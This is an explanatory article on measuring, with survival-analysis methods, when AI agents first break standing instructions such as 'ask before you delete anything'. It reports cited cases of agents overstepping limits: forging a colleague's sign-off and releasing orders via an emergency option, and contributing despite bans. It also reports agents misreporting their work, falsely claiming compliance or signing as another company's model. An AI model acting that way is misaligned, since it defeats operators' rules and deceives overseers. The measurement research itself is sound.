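# Measuring how long AI agents keep following standing instructions

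## What standing instructions are and why one pass rate does not describe them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using tools. It reads files, runs commands, searches the web or sends messages, takes in the results, and continues until the task is complete. People who give an agent a task usually add rules, such as "ask before you delete anything", "never edit the payroll folder" or "reply only in French". Such a rule is a standing instruction. Its author states it once, and the agent must follow it until someone revokes it or the session ends.

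Agents do not always keep to these rules throughout a long job. An agent may ask permission for nine deletions and carry out the tenth without asking. Testers usually measure this with a pass rate, the share of many runs that contain no violation, meaning an action or output that breaks an instruction still in force. A pass rate does not show when violations happened, which an operator needs to know before letting the agent work four times as long as it did in the test. Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods for studying the time until an event, such as a patient's death or the failure of a machine part. For agents, the event is the first violation in a run, and its time is the step at which it happens.

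A reader who works through the method will be able to mark in the logs of an agent's runs the step at which the agent first broke each rule, estimate how the risk of a violation changes as runs get longer, and test what raises that risk. The results help an operator decide which rules to leave to the model and which to enforce with ordinary software that blocks violations regardless of the model's output.

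### How an agent runs

A language model only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, builds the model's input, runs its tools and manages its history. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request and the other instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model then either requests a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder, or writes a message to the user. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model writes a message without requesting another tool call. Anthropic describes the same loop for its coding agent, Claude Code.

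Each model output, usually one tool call or one reply, counts as one step. The full sequence of actions and results is a run, or trajectory. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together. This matters for standing instructions because a count of violations doesn't show whether the model disregarded a rule in its input or the harness dropped the rule from the input.

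The context is the text that the model can see when it produces its next output. It grows with every tool result, so a ten-word rule at the start of a run may be followed by many thousands of words of file contents and command output two hundred steps later. Its maximum size, the context window, is measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. According to Anthropic's documentation, its recent models have windows of 1 million tokens. Long jobs can still fill a window because, as Bolin notes, a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

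When the context gets close to the limit, most harnesses compact it by replacing older parts with a shorter summary. In Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), this happens by default at 90% of the window. UK AISI's *Compaction* page lists several methods. A model can summarize the history, the harness can delete old tool results or the oldest messages, or the model's provider can compress the conversation in its own format. Inspect's summary method keeps the system messages and the original input and replaces everything after them, so a rule that the user added halfway through the conversation lasts only if the summary includes it.

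### Where standing instructions live

Many standing instructions are in the system prompt, the text that a developer places ahead of every conversation. Others have a lower rank. In Codex, every item in the initial prompt has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. From highest to lowest, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. Bolin explains that the rules on when to ask permission for a command go in a developer message, while the user's own collected instructions go in a user message. The same instruction, such as "ask before you delete anything", can therefore rank higher or lower depending on who wrote it and where.

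Coding agents also read instruction files, which are plain-text documents stored with a project. Claude Code reads a file named CLAUDE.md at the start of each session. AGENTS.md serves the same purpose across tools from different companies. OpenAI (2025) released the format in August 2025 and by December counted more than 60,000 open-source projects and agent frameworks that had adopted it. Claude Code can also keep a memory, made up of notes that it writes from the user's corrections and loads in part at the start of later sessions. A user can also type a rule into the conversation at any point.

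These places differ in when a rule enters the context and whether it stays there. According to Anthropic, Claude Code rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk after each compaction and puts it back in the context. A CLAUDE.md in a subfolder enters the context only when the agent works with a file in that subfolder, and after compaction it stays out until the agent does so again. A rule given in conversation has no copy on disk unless someone saves one. An agent can hardly follow a rule that is no longer in its context, so anyone who logs violations also has to log whether the rule was present.

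An agent may also fail to follow an instruction that is in its context. Anthropic tells users that Claude treats instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration", and recommends a hook, a command that the harness runs at a fixed point, for anything that must happen every time. It also advises keeping each file under 200 lines, saying that longer files reduce adherence. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026), the one controlled test of that advice on coding agents' files, varied the length from 25 to 500 lines and found no detectable difference in compliance with a simple rule.

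### Hazard and the survival curve

Let T be the step at which the first violation in a run occurs. The hazard at step t is the probability that the first violation comes at exactly that step, given that none has come before:

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

Suppose a tester has 1,000 runs, and in 40 of them the agent broke the rule in the first ten steps. That leaves 960 runs with no violation at the start of step 11. If 12 of those have their first violation at step 11, the hazard at that step is 12 / 960, or 1.25%. The calculation excludes the 40 earlier failures because they have already had their first violation.

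The survival curve gives the share of runs that are still clean after each step. To be clean after step t, a run has to get through step 1, then step 2, and so on up to t, so the curve is a product:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

If the hazards at the first three steps are 10%, 5% and zero, S(3) is 0.90 × 0.95 × 1, or 85.5%. The survival curve can only fall or stay level, while the hazard can rise or fall. The hazard shows more clearly when an agent is most likely to break an instruction.

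In these terms, the pass rate of a 100-step test is S(100), a single point on the curve. Infinitely many curves go through it.

### Two agents with the same pass rate

Two hypothetical agents each complete 80% of 100-step runs without a violation. The steady-risk agent has the same hazard at every step, about 0.22%. The early-risk agent breaks the rule only in its first five steps, with a hazard of about 4.4% at each. If both patterns continue beyond 100 steps, the shares of runs without a violation are as follows.

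| After step | Steady-risk agent | Early-risk agent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 80% |
| 100 | 80% | 80% |
| 200 | 64% | 80% |
| 400 | 41% | 80% |

An operator who knows only the pass rate would wrongly treat the two agents alike. A person who watches the first five steps of each run will see every first violation by the early-risk agent, but will catch only about one in eighteen of the steady-risk agent's runs that go wrong by step 100.

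Dividing a long job into shorter sessions also affects these agents differently. Suppose the operator splits 400 steps into four fresh, independent sessions of 100 steps each. The probability that all four are clean is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%. The steady-risk agent has the same 41% chance without the split. The early-risk agent's chance of a clean job drops from 80% to 41%, because every new session begins with the five dangerous steps. Splitting the job would help an agent whose hazard rises in proportion to the step number. If that agent has an 80% pass rate at 100 steps, it has only about a 3% chance of being clean at 400, and four short sessions would raise that to 41%.

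The 41% is the same in each case because it depends only on the pass rate for a short session. Anthropic recommends a measure of this sort, pass^k, which is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k separate trials. It suits a business that runs many short jobs and wants all of them to go well, but it cannot replace a test of one long run. The related measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, is little use for rules about irreversible actions, because a successful trial does not restore files that the agent deleted in an earlier one.

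Real models differ in the shape of their hazards. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports on 84,540 runs of up to 20 steps. Some models had a nearly flat hazard, some had a spike at the start and some had two peaks. At each step, the agents chose between waiting for a larger reward and taking a smaller one at once. The task allowed either choice, so taking the smaller reward was a lapse of patience, not a broken rule. The models were small or old by the standards of late 2026. Although the results are good evidence that these shapes exist, they give little indication of which shape a current agent will have with a given instruction.

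### From drifting chatbots to survival analysis

Much of this work goes back to a study of chatbots without tools. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same model talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." Afterwards, they replaced the message to the chatbot under test at each round with a fixed probe question and scored its new answer with a short program. For the French rule, the score was a language detector's confidence that the answer was in French.

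Averaged over 200 conversations with LLaMA2-chat-70B, a model from 2023, adherence fell noticeably within the eight rounds. The chatbot also began to adopt its partner's instruction. Li and colleagues then examined attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text as it picks the next word. In a smaller model of the same family, the share of attention on the system prompt dropped sharply from one turn to the next. They showed that attention to the prompt and adherence decline together, and hypothesized that the first decline causes the second.

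Their curve shows the average score for each round, which differs from a survival curve. If a chatbot told to speak French lapses into English at round three and returns to French at round five, the average falls and then recovers. A survival analysis would record the violation at round three and count the conversation as violated from then on. The average is arguably more useful for instructions about style, but when an instruction covers deletions or payments, the first lapse may already do the damage.

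Newer models still drift from their instructions. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Model judges rated how strongly the symptoms showed. Repeating the full persona description during the conversation reduced the modelled rate of drift by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22–27%. Corrections aimed at the specific behaviour that had slipped reduced it by 87%, but no method eliminated drift.

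Personas fade gradually. McMillan studied something closer to a standing instruction for an agent, a line in CLAUDE.md that required a fixed comment at the top of every function the agent wrote or changed. Over 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, each further function in a session was associated with about 5.6% lower odds (the probability of following the rule divided by the probability of not following it). Much of the decline came within the first three or four functions, and the median first omission was at the fourth. McMillan noticed the pattern during the analysis rather than setting out to test it, and it appeared in two of the three tasks that involved many functions, so the 5.6% figure should not be applied to other rules. But a single compliance rate for all sessions would have hidden the decline.

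Researchers began to apply survival analysis to such failures in 2025. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) used the two formulas above to follow nine models as a simulated user pressed them to give up a correct answer. Bogdanov and colleagues applied the approach to agents in 2026. Both groups chose events that are easy to recognise. The first tracked wrong answers to questions with known solutions, and the second tracked a fixed phrase that claims the reward. An instruction such as "Ask before you delete anything" is harder to score, because someone must first decide whether overwriting a file counts as deleting it and whether permission for one folder extends to another.

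## Deciding what counts as a violation and how to detect it

To record the first violation in a run, a tester has to define a violation precisely enough that two people reading the same log would mark the same step.

### From a written rule to a recorded event

The table shows one way to do this for "ask before you delete anything".

| What to settle | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| Scope | Removing a file, folder or database table, or overwriting a whole file. Changing lines inside a file does not count. |
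| Start | The first step at which the rule is in the model's input. |
| End | The user withdraws the rule, or the session ends. |
| Exceptions | Files that the agent created during the same run, and items that the user has named and allowed the agent to delete. |
| Attempt or completion | Issuing the command counts, even if the deletion fails. The log records the outcome separately. |
| Date | The step at which the agent issues the command. |

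Other testers could reasonably choose different definitions, but they should choose them before looking at any runs, because definitions are easy to adjust afterwards towards a preferred result.

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, defined compliance and violation in advance. They studied the rules that open-source projects set for AI-written contributions. Some projects ban them, while others require the contributor to disclose the use of AI, run certain checks or leave a step to a human. Where a project requires checks, an agent complies if it runs at least one, even if the check fails, and violates the rule only if it runs none. Where a project bans AI contributions, an agent complies only if it states that it is declining because of the ban. A run that produces no contribution and no such statement counts as neither compliance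 nor violation. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex ended 19 runs without a contribution, and in all 19 it had failed to solve the task or abandoned it. Counting every missing contribution as compliance would have wrongly credited it with 19 refusals.

Some steps will remain unclear. Yang and colleagues counted uncertain cases as non-compliance, which is cautious when measuring a pass rate but riskier when measuring when the first violation occurred, because one doubtful step early in a run ends the clean period. A tester can give uncertain steps their own code and run the analysis twice, once counting them as violations and once not. Testers also need a rule for unreadable output. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) defines the event as the first minute in which an agent outputs "I eat the marshmallow" and excludes wrongly formatted steps under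 rules set beforehand.

Researchers also differ on whether an attempt counts as a violation. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, graded the agent's tool call. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, counted a violation only if the protected item, such as a payment without the required approval, changed. In one of their runs, an agent tried to sign off a batch of orders under another person's name. The tool rejected the signature, and the agent then released the orders through an emergency option. Chen's definition would date the violation to the attempted signature rather than the later release, so a log should record both steps.

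### Dating the act

A violation occurs at the step where the agent acts, which can be long before anyone notices. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, measured this delay in 1,184 failed runs of coding agents. A model drafted the labels, and two people independently checked each run and settled the final labels. The median decisive error came at step 7, and the median first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16. In one run, a command to enter the project's folder failed silently at step 2. The agent built an entire website in the wrong place, and the first error message appeared at step 23.

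Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found a similar delay in 95 failed runs, mostly of teams of agents answering research questions. In the 88 runs from their main source, the fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before it showed was 67% of the run's length. People had already marked a decisive step in those 88 runs, and Wang and colleagues placed the fault's origin before that step in 37 runs, at that step in 40 and after it in 11. They used a language model to annotate the runs and report no check of its agreement with human annotators, so the exact percentages are less reliable than Zhao and colleagues' step counts.

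Most of these faults were wrong assumptions or invented facts, not broken rules. The closest category in Zhao and colleagues' data, ignoring or forgetting an explicit requirement, accounts for 14.9% of the decisive errors. But a survival analysis has the same problem if the tester dates violations by when they are discovered. An agent that fails early will look like one that fails late, and a run that ends before its violation is discovered will be recorded as clean.

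Both groups also identified the decisive error by looking back from how the run ended. That method does not suit a standing instruction, because whether step 12 broke the rule should depend only on the first 12 steps. Permission the user gives at step 15 does not erase a violation at step 12. An omission becomes a violation only when a deadline passes. If the rule is "run the tests before you commit", an agent that hasn't run the tests breaks it when it commits.

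### Unread, lost or not followed

An operator needs to know the cause of a violation as well as its date to decide what to repair. The agent may never have read the rule, the harness may have dropped the rule from the context, or the agent may have broken the rule while it was still in its context.

In most of the violations that Yang and colleagues recorded, the agent had not read the rule it broke. They gave four coding agents 106 software issues to fix in copies of 49 real projects, whose rules were in files such as the contributing guidelines. Agents opened the relevant file in 12 of the 347 unaided runs where the harness did not load it automatically. In 242 of the 248 violations in unaided runs, the agent never opened the file. These runs therefore mainly measure whether agents look for rules, rather than whether they follow rules they have seen.

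To test whether agents broke rules because they had not seen them, Yang and colleagues copied the exact clause into AGENTS.md, which every agent loads at the start. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then disclosed its use of AI in 77% of runs, up from 37%, and GPT-5.3-Codex in 60%, up from 17%, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not improve. Much of the failure to disclose therefore came from agents not having seen the rule. But agents mostly ignored bans on AI contributions even with the ban in the context. Three of the four never refused to contribute, and GPT-5.5 refused in 3 of 30 runs.

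A rule can also disappear from an agent's context during a run. Chen gave agents rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, compacted the context into a summary, and then asked for the forbidden action. A model judge checked whether each summary still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 cases where the judge found it in the summary and in 38% of the 315 cases where it was missing. This check is fallible. A keyword search agreed with the judge in 83% of cases, and when Chen had three judges score a set of summaries, one labelled every summary as having lost the rule.

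Lee and colleagues studied agents doing office work in simulated organisations, where the only way to finish the task was to break a rule. In one version of each task, the rule was in an internal document. A program searched the tool results for the last line of the rule. In runs where the harness kept pressing the agent to finish, the program found that line in 99.1% of 1,016 violations. In 87 of a sample of 98 of these violations, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before acting. The same search found nothing in 2,328 runs that contained no rule. These results are strong evidence that agents read the rule and did not follow it, but they do not quite prove that the rule was still in the agents' context when they broke it, because the harness summarises long conversations.

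A tester can find out why an agent broke a rule by saving the exact input to the model at every step. If the rule never appears in the input, the agent never read it. If it appears earlier but is missing at the step of the violation, the harness dropped it. If it is present at that step, the agent did not follow it. A text search can distinguish most of these cases, but a person or a model has to read any summary that might paraphrase the rule.

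McMillan's Claude Code sessions show how hard it is to tell from the output alone why an agent breaks a rule. After agents first omitted the required comment, they still added it to 55% of later functions, so in many of these sessions they had not lost the rule altogether. But McMillan could not tell whether agents omitted the comment because they had failed to take up the rule at the start or because its influence gradually weakened later.

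### Checks in code

A short program that applies a fixed test to the log is the most consistent detector, since it always gives the same result for the same run. McMillan's program, for example, parsed the code the agent wrote and checked whether each new or changed function began with exactly "// @tracked".

Such a marker needs a baseline measured without the instruction. Agents that had not received McMillan's rule wrote 1,669 functions and never added the marker, so its appearance in other sessions was a response to the rule. In Yang and colleagues' study, by contrast, GPT-5.5 ran the required checks in 23 of 25 unaided runs and in 23 of 25 runs with the rule in its context. It evidently ran the checks by default, so a test without a baseline would have reported 92% adherence to a rule that the agent had almost certainly not read.

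For a prohibition, the baseline is how often the agent commits the act when nothing forbids it. Chen's agents did so in 47% of cases without a rule and in none with the rule in full view. If they had never attempted the act without the rule, zero violations would not have shown obedience. An agent can also avoid violations by doing too little. Lee and colleagues found that one small model, gpt-oss-20b, often used none of the work tools, so some of its runs without violations reflect a failure to do the job.

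A code check can pass an output that satisfies the wording of a rule but is false. When Yang and colleagues told agents to disclose their use of AI, GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes signed their work as Claude, another company's model. A search for a disclosure statement would have passed this work. The agents' own reports are even weaker evidence. In a sample of 178 violations, Lee and colleagues' agents claimed compliance in 60 of their final reports. Lee and colleagues scored the runs using the tools' audit logs and the state of the server after the run, not the reports.

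### Model judges and false first violations

No short program can decide whether a reply is polite. For rules like this, testers usually use a judge, which is a language model that checks an output against a rule. Judges make mistakes, and false positives matter more when testers are looking for the first violation, because a single one can make the agent appear to fail too early.

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, tested whether chatbots keep to rules such as "All responses must be snarky" over conversations of 50 turns. To validate their judges, they had two commercial models write answers to 500 pairs of rules and tasks, one meant to follow the rule and one meant to break it. The judge they chose, GPT-oss-120B, passed only 0.7% of the violating answers but marked 11.5% of the compliant ones as violations.

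Suppose that a chatbot follows its rule perfectly for 50 turns and that the judge's errors are independent from turn to turn. The probability of at least one false violation is

1 − (1 − 0.115)^50 = 99.8%

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 11.5% of compliant answers, with independent errors on each turn. About half of the conversations in which a chatbot follows every instruction would then show a "first violation" by turn 6, and a survival analysis would report a steady hazard of 11.5% per turn. GLM-4.7, the most accurate of the four candidate judges, wrongly flagged 8.9% of compliant answers. At that rate, 99.1% of fully compliant conversations would still show a false violation within 50 turns.

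Independence is an extreme assumption. If the judge instead misread certain rules and erred on them at every turn, only 11.5% of perfect conversations would show a false violation, all at turn 1. The true figure probably lies between this and the one for independent errors. The 11.5% may also be somewhat too high, because Canaverde and colleagues checked only some of the test answers by hand, and some of the "compliant" ones may have broken their rule. Even so, a judge with independent errors would have to keep its error rate at about 0.1% per turn for fewer than 5% of perfect 50-turn conversations to show a false violation.

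Canaverde and colleagues' own results suffer much less, because they report the share of successful answers at each turn, so an error at one turn does not count against later ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general relation between true and measured rates. With this judge's error rates it becomes

flagged share = 0.115 + 0.873 × true share of violations

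A perfect chatbot would therefore score about 88% at every turn. That is too low, but because it is constant, a true fall of 20 points would still appear as a fall of about 17.5. The errors do add up when an answer has to satisfy several rules at once. With three rules, a perfect chatbot would score about 69%, again assuming independent errors.

The safest remedy is for a person to read the flagged turns in order until they find a real violation. This works well if the judge rarely misses violations, but it takes time. A 50-turn conversation with no violations would produce nearly six false flags on average, so 200 such conversations would produce about 1,150. The 0.7% miss rate may also be too low, because it comes from answers that a model wrote to break the rule on purpose, and accidental violations are likely to be subtler.

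A tester can also require two judges to agree. If GPT-oss-120B and GLM-4.7 erred independently, they would both flag a compliant answer about 1% of the time. Over 50 turns, that would still produce a false violation in about 40% of conversations that had no real ones. The two models probably share some mistakes, which would make the rate higher. Requiring agreement can leave fewer flagged answers for a person to check, but a person still has to check them. Yang and colleagues also required their judge to cite evidence from the log for every answer, and people who checked a random sample of its decisions found no errors.

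Where only a rate is needed, the tester can correct it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a sample with known labels to estimate the judge's error rates and then reverses their effect:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If the judge flags 20% of answers at some turn, the corrected estimate is (0.20 − 0.115) / (0.988 − 0.115), or 9.7%. The correction does not identify which flags were false, so it cannot fix the turns recorded for first violations. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator is then close to zero. Reusing the error rates for a different model also requires assuming that the judge errs in the same way on both models.

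A judge must also be given enough information. Canaverde and colleagues' judge was given one answer and one rule, which is enough to recognise snark. To decide whether a deletion had permission, a judge would also need the earlier turns. Including the wording of the rule helps too. When Zhao and colleagues had a model monitor runs from their opening steps, it caught 3% of the failures caused by ignored requirements when given only the task's name, and 22% when also given the requirements.

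Finally, the violations a judge notices have to be recorded as violations. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined a company's food-ordering agent. Its automated quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and no correction can recover a rate from zero flags. Yet in a set of 220 conversations, the automated judge's written notes described a mishandled confirmation or shopping cart in 114. The scoring form had no category for either problem, so the judge recorded 113 of these as "brand voice" faults, and the gate did not use the scores. A judge's form should have a separate field for each standing instruction.

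### Proxy rules and rules that matter

McMillan's marker is a harmless rule used as a proxy for the ones an operator cares about. It is easy to detect, applies to every coding task, and is too simple to misunderstand. It also gives an observation for each function, 16,050 in all, which made it possible to see compliance fall within a session. A rule about deletions or payments may apply only once or twice in a run, so a tester needs far more runs to estimate its hazard.

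But adding a comment doesn't interfere with the agent's task, while following a consequential rule often does. McMillan therefore treats the compliance rate as specific to the marker, and suggests only that the shape of the decline might carry over to other rules. Even that is doubtful for prohibitions. When Yang and colleagues told agents which clause they had broken and asked them to fix the violation, agents that had skipped required checks ran them in 90–100% of cases, but agents that had contributed to a project despite a ban withdrew their work in only 0–23%. Formatting rules and markers require an agent to add something, so good results on them are weak evidence that it will obey a prohibition.

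Proxies are most useful for comparing conditions, such as two versions of a harness, with little effort. To measure the level of risk, a tester needs to use the real rule, in a sandbox where breaking it does no harm. If a proxy is the only option, it should at least place the same kind of demand on the agent. For example, a ban on renaming files without permission, tested in a task that is quicker with renaming, is a better proxy for "ask before you delete anything" than a rule requiring a comment at the top of each function.

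## Choosing the clock and counting opportunities

The same violation might occur at step 150, in the agent's third reply, after 90,000 tokens, at its sixth deletion and on its second day of work. A survival analysis can measure time in any of these units, and the choice can change the shape of the hazard.

| Clock | What it counts | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Model outputs | At what point in a run should someone watch the agent? |
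| Turns | User messages, each with all the work the agent does before replying | After how many exchanges should a user restate the rule? |
| Tokens | Text in the context, or text processed since the start | Does the risk grow as text accumulates? |
| Tool calls | Commands, searches, messages and other actions | How many violations come with every thousand actions? |
| Opportunities | Steps at which the rule applies and the agent could break it | How reliably does the agent follow the rule when it matters? |
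| Wall-clock time | Hours or days | How many violations should an operator expect each week? |
| Human time | Hours a skilled person would need for the task | Do agents break the rule more often on more demanding tasks? |

Human time is measured for a whole task, so it can't be used to locate a violation within a run. Tokens need two counts, one for the current context and one for the whole run, because compaction shrinks the context but not the total.

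Wang and colleagues describe a run in which these clocks diverge. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for an answer. The run lasted 98 actions and 22 minutes, but the agent made only two external changes, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message. Wang and colleagues also point out that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into an eighty-operation one. On a step clock, an agent that fails repeatedly can appear to break its rules less often because the extra steps enlarge the denominator.

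### Why the denominator should be opportunities

If an agent has no reason to delete files for 200 steps, those steps don't show that it would obey an instruction not to delete them. In process mining, where researchers compare the logs of business processes with rules, a log "vacuously" satisfies a rule if the event that triggers the rule never occurs (*Explain, Adapt and Retrain*, 2023). Each occurrence of the trigger is called an activation and ends in either a fulfilment or a violation. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) describes a violation ratio that divides violations by activations rather than by all events. By convention, the ratio is zero for a log with no activations, but for agents it is safer to leave the value blank because a zero looks like perfect obedience.

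The hazard per step is the product of two quantities:

h(t) = a(t) × v(t)

Among runs that have not yet broken the rule, a(t) is the share that have an opportunity to break it at step t, and v(t) is the share of those with an opportunity that break it then. A rising h(t) may mean that the agent breaks the rule more often when it has an opportunity, or only that it has more opportunities.

Suppose an agent does 1,000 runs of 300 steps each under the instruction "ask before you delete anything". In each run, it has one file to delete in the first hundred steps, two in the next hundred, and ten in the last hundred, when it cleans up. The deletions are evenly spaced within each hundred steps, and each one has a 2% chance of happening without the agent asking first. The expected results, rounded, are as follows.

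| Steps | Clean runs at the start | Deletions up to the first violation | First violations | Hazard per step | Hazard per deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.02% | 2% |
| 101–200 | 980 | 1,940 | 39 | 0.04% | 2% |
| 201–300 | 941 | 8,610 | 172 | 0.20% | 2% |

The hazard per step rises tenfold. A tester who saw only that column might conclude that the agent forgets the rule as its context grows, although its behaviour at each deletion never changes. The hazard per step can also stay flat while the agent becomes less careful, if deletions become rarer.

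The same problem affects scores for self-driving cars. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) checks 25 rules at every step of a simulated drive and divides each rule's violations by the total number of steps. As the paper notes, a rule that rarely applies therefore scores high almost automatically. The paper defends the score for comparing two drivers in the same scenario, where each rule applies about equally often to both. That defence is weaker for agents, which may take different routes through the same task and so have different numbers of opportunities to follow each rule.

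Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, use reports from California road tests between December 2017 and November 2019 to show how much the denominator can matter. Waymo recorded 224 disengagements (exits from autonomous mode) and Zoox recorded 58, but Zoox had about seven times as many per thousand miles, 0.593 against 0.083. For AI agents, Pan and colleagues suggest task-hours or tool calls in place of miles. Either is better than a bare count, but an agent can make hundreds of tool calls without reaching a situation where a given rule applies.

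### What counts as an opportunity

For "ask before you delete anything", an opportunity is any step where the agent deletes something or asks to. For "reply only in French", every reply is one. For "send a report each day", every deadline is one.

Opportunities to break a ban are harder to count. Every edit to the payroll folder breaks the rule "never edit the payroll folder", so a tester who counted edits as opportunities would always find a violation rate of 100%. The opportunities are the steps at which the agent had a reason to edit the folder, but ordinary logs seldom show which steps those were. A tester can instead build a known number of such points into the task, as Chen did by asking agents directly for the forbidden action, though some runs never reach them. *PROBE* (2026), a study of automated auditing for agents that use tools, found that many of its most severe policies could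 be broken only after the agent had moved from looking things up to changing data or handling a multi-leg booking.

In some experiments, such as Bogdanov and colleagues', agents could lapse at every step, so the hazard per step is also the hazard per opportunity. McMillan used a separate opportunity clock, which placed functions in the order the agent wrote them. His tasks ranged from one function per session to an average of 17.5, and a session with more functions is more likely to contain an omission even if the agent is equally likely to omit the comment from each one.

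Opportunities can also differ in kind. Late in McMillan's sessions, overall compliance seemed to recover because the agents were writing more page and layout files, where compliance had been high throughout. Compliance in component files, which hold parts of a page, kept falling. In the task of building an analytics dashboard, it fell from 98% in the first three positions to 66% in positions 4 to 15 and 14% in positions 16 to 23. A log therefore needs to record the kind of each opportunity, such as whether it involved deleting one file or a whole folder.

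Engineers who certify safety equipment also choose between these measures. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) explains that under the international standard IEC 61508, a safety function needed no more than once a year gets a probability of failure per demand, while one that acts more often or continuously gets a rate of failures per hour. A rule about deletions resembles the rarely needed function, and a rule about the language of every reply is closer to the continuous one.

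An operator who wants a weekly forecast can convert from opportunities to calendar time. If the agent breaks the rule at 2% of deletions and makes 30 deletions a week, the chance of at least one violation in a week is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. The 2% has to be measured on deletions like those in the real job. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) also converts counts of usage tasks into calendar time. It warns that a test case counts as more than one ordinary use because testers prefer cases that are likely to fail. A test that tempts an agent to break its rules likewise counts as more than one ordinary opportunity.

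### When the clock starts

The clock can start when the run begins, when the rule enters the context, or when someone last restated the rule. Medical researchers face a similar choice. *Modelling time to event with observations made at arbitrary times* (2011) notes that different time scales give different estimates, and cites a comparison of breast cancer models that measured time either as a woman's age or from the birth of her first child. The equivalent of age for an agent is its step number in the run, which suits an operator deciding when to watch the agent. Time since the rule entered the context is better for studying whether adherence fades.

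With the second starting point, the clock never starts in some runs. In most of Yang and colleagues' unaided runs, for example, the agent never opened the file that contained the rule, so those runs contribute no time at risk.

When a rule arrives partway through a run, the analysis needs what statisticians call delayed entry. At each step, it divides the number of first violations by the number of runs that could have their first violation at that step, called the risk set. Under the conditions in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* (Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz, 2024), applied to agents, a run is in the risk set only if it is still under observation, has already received the rule and has not yet violated it.

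Suppose 100 runs have a rule from step 1 and another 100 receive it just before step 51, with a hazard of 1% per step while the rule is in force. By the end of step 50, about 40 runs in the early group have broken the rule. Counting all 200 runs as at risk gives a survival estimate of 80%, but the correct figure is about 60%, because the late group had no rule to break. From step 51, the risk set should include runs from both groups that have not yet broken the rule.

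If a run enters after step 50, its chance of staying clean through step t is S(t) / S(50). *Bayesian Survival Analysis Using the rstanarm R Package* (2020) gives this as the general formula for delayed entry. Here S(100) is 36.6% and S(50) is 60.5%, so the run has a 36.6 / 60.5 = 60.5% chance of staying clean through step 100.

If the clock starts when the rule arrives, each run begins at zero and needs no correction. But the analysis mixes rules that arrived at step 1 with rules that arrived at step 51, when the context was already long. Users may also add a rule because the agent has just done something worrying, which would bias the results. In tests, choosing the arrival step at random avoids that bias.

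### Keeping or resetting the clock after a reminder

The table shows one run on three clocks. The rule first appears in the model's input at step 41, a reminder appears at step 121, and the agent breaks the rule at step 150.

| Clock | Before the reminder | After the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Steps since the run began | 41 to 120, clean | 121 to 150, violation at 150 |
| Steps since the rule arrived | 1 to 80, clean | 81 to 110, violation at 110 |
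| Steps since anyone last stated the rule | 1 to 80, clean | 1 to 30, violation at 30 |

Medical statisticians use "clock forward" when time keeps counting after an intermediate event and "clock reset" when it returns to zero. *Multi-state model for studying an intermediate event using time-dependent covariates* describes the trade-off for patients whose cancer returns. Clock forward requires delayed entry, because patients join the recurrence group at different times. Clock reset is easier, but makes the hazards before and after recurrence harder to compare. *Exploring different research questions via complex multi-state models* adds that an analysis can use clock forward for some events and clock reset for others.

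Resetting the clock makes most sense if a reminder returns the agent to the state it was in when it first received the rule. The evidence that reminders do this is mixed. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark built from 57 long sessions with Claude Code and Codex, measured whether models drift from their usual manner as assistants. A single anchoring intervention restored that manner for nearly all measured targets, with no detectable decay over the periods tested. But in Leins and colleagues' role-play conversations, a two-sentence reminder reduced drift by only about a quarter. Both results concern manner and persona, so neither establishes how a reminder affects compliance with a rule about deletions. The safest course is to record both clocks and check which one predicts violations better.

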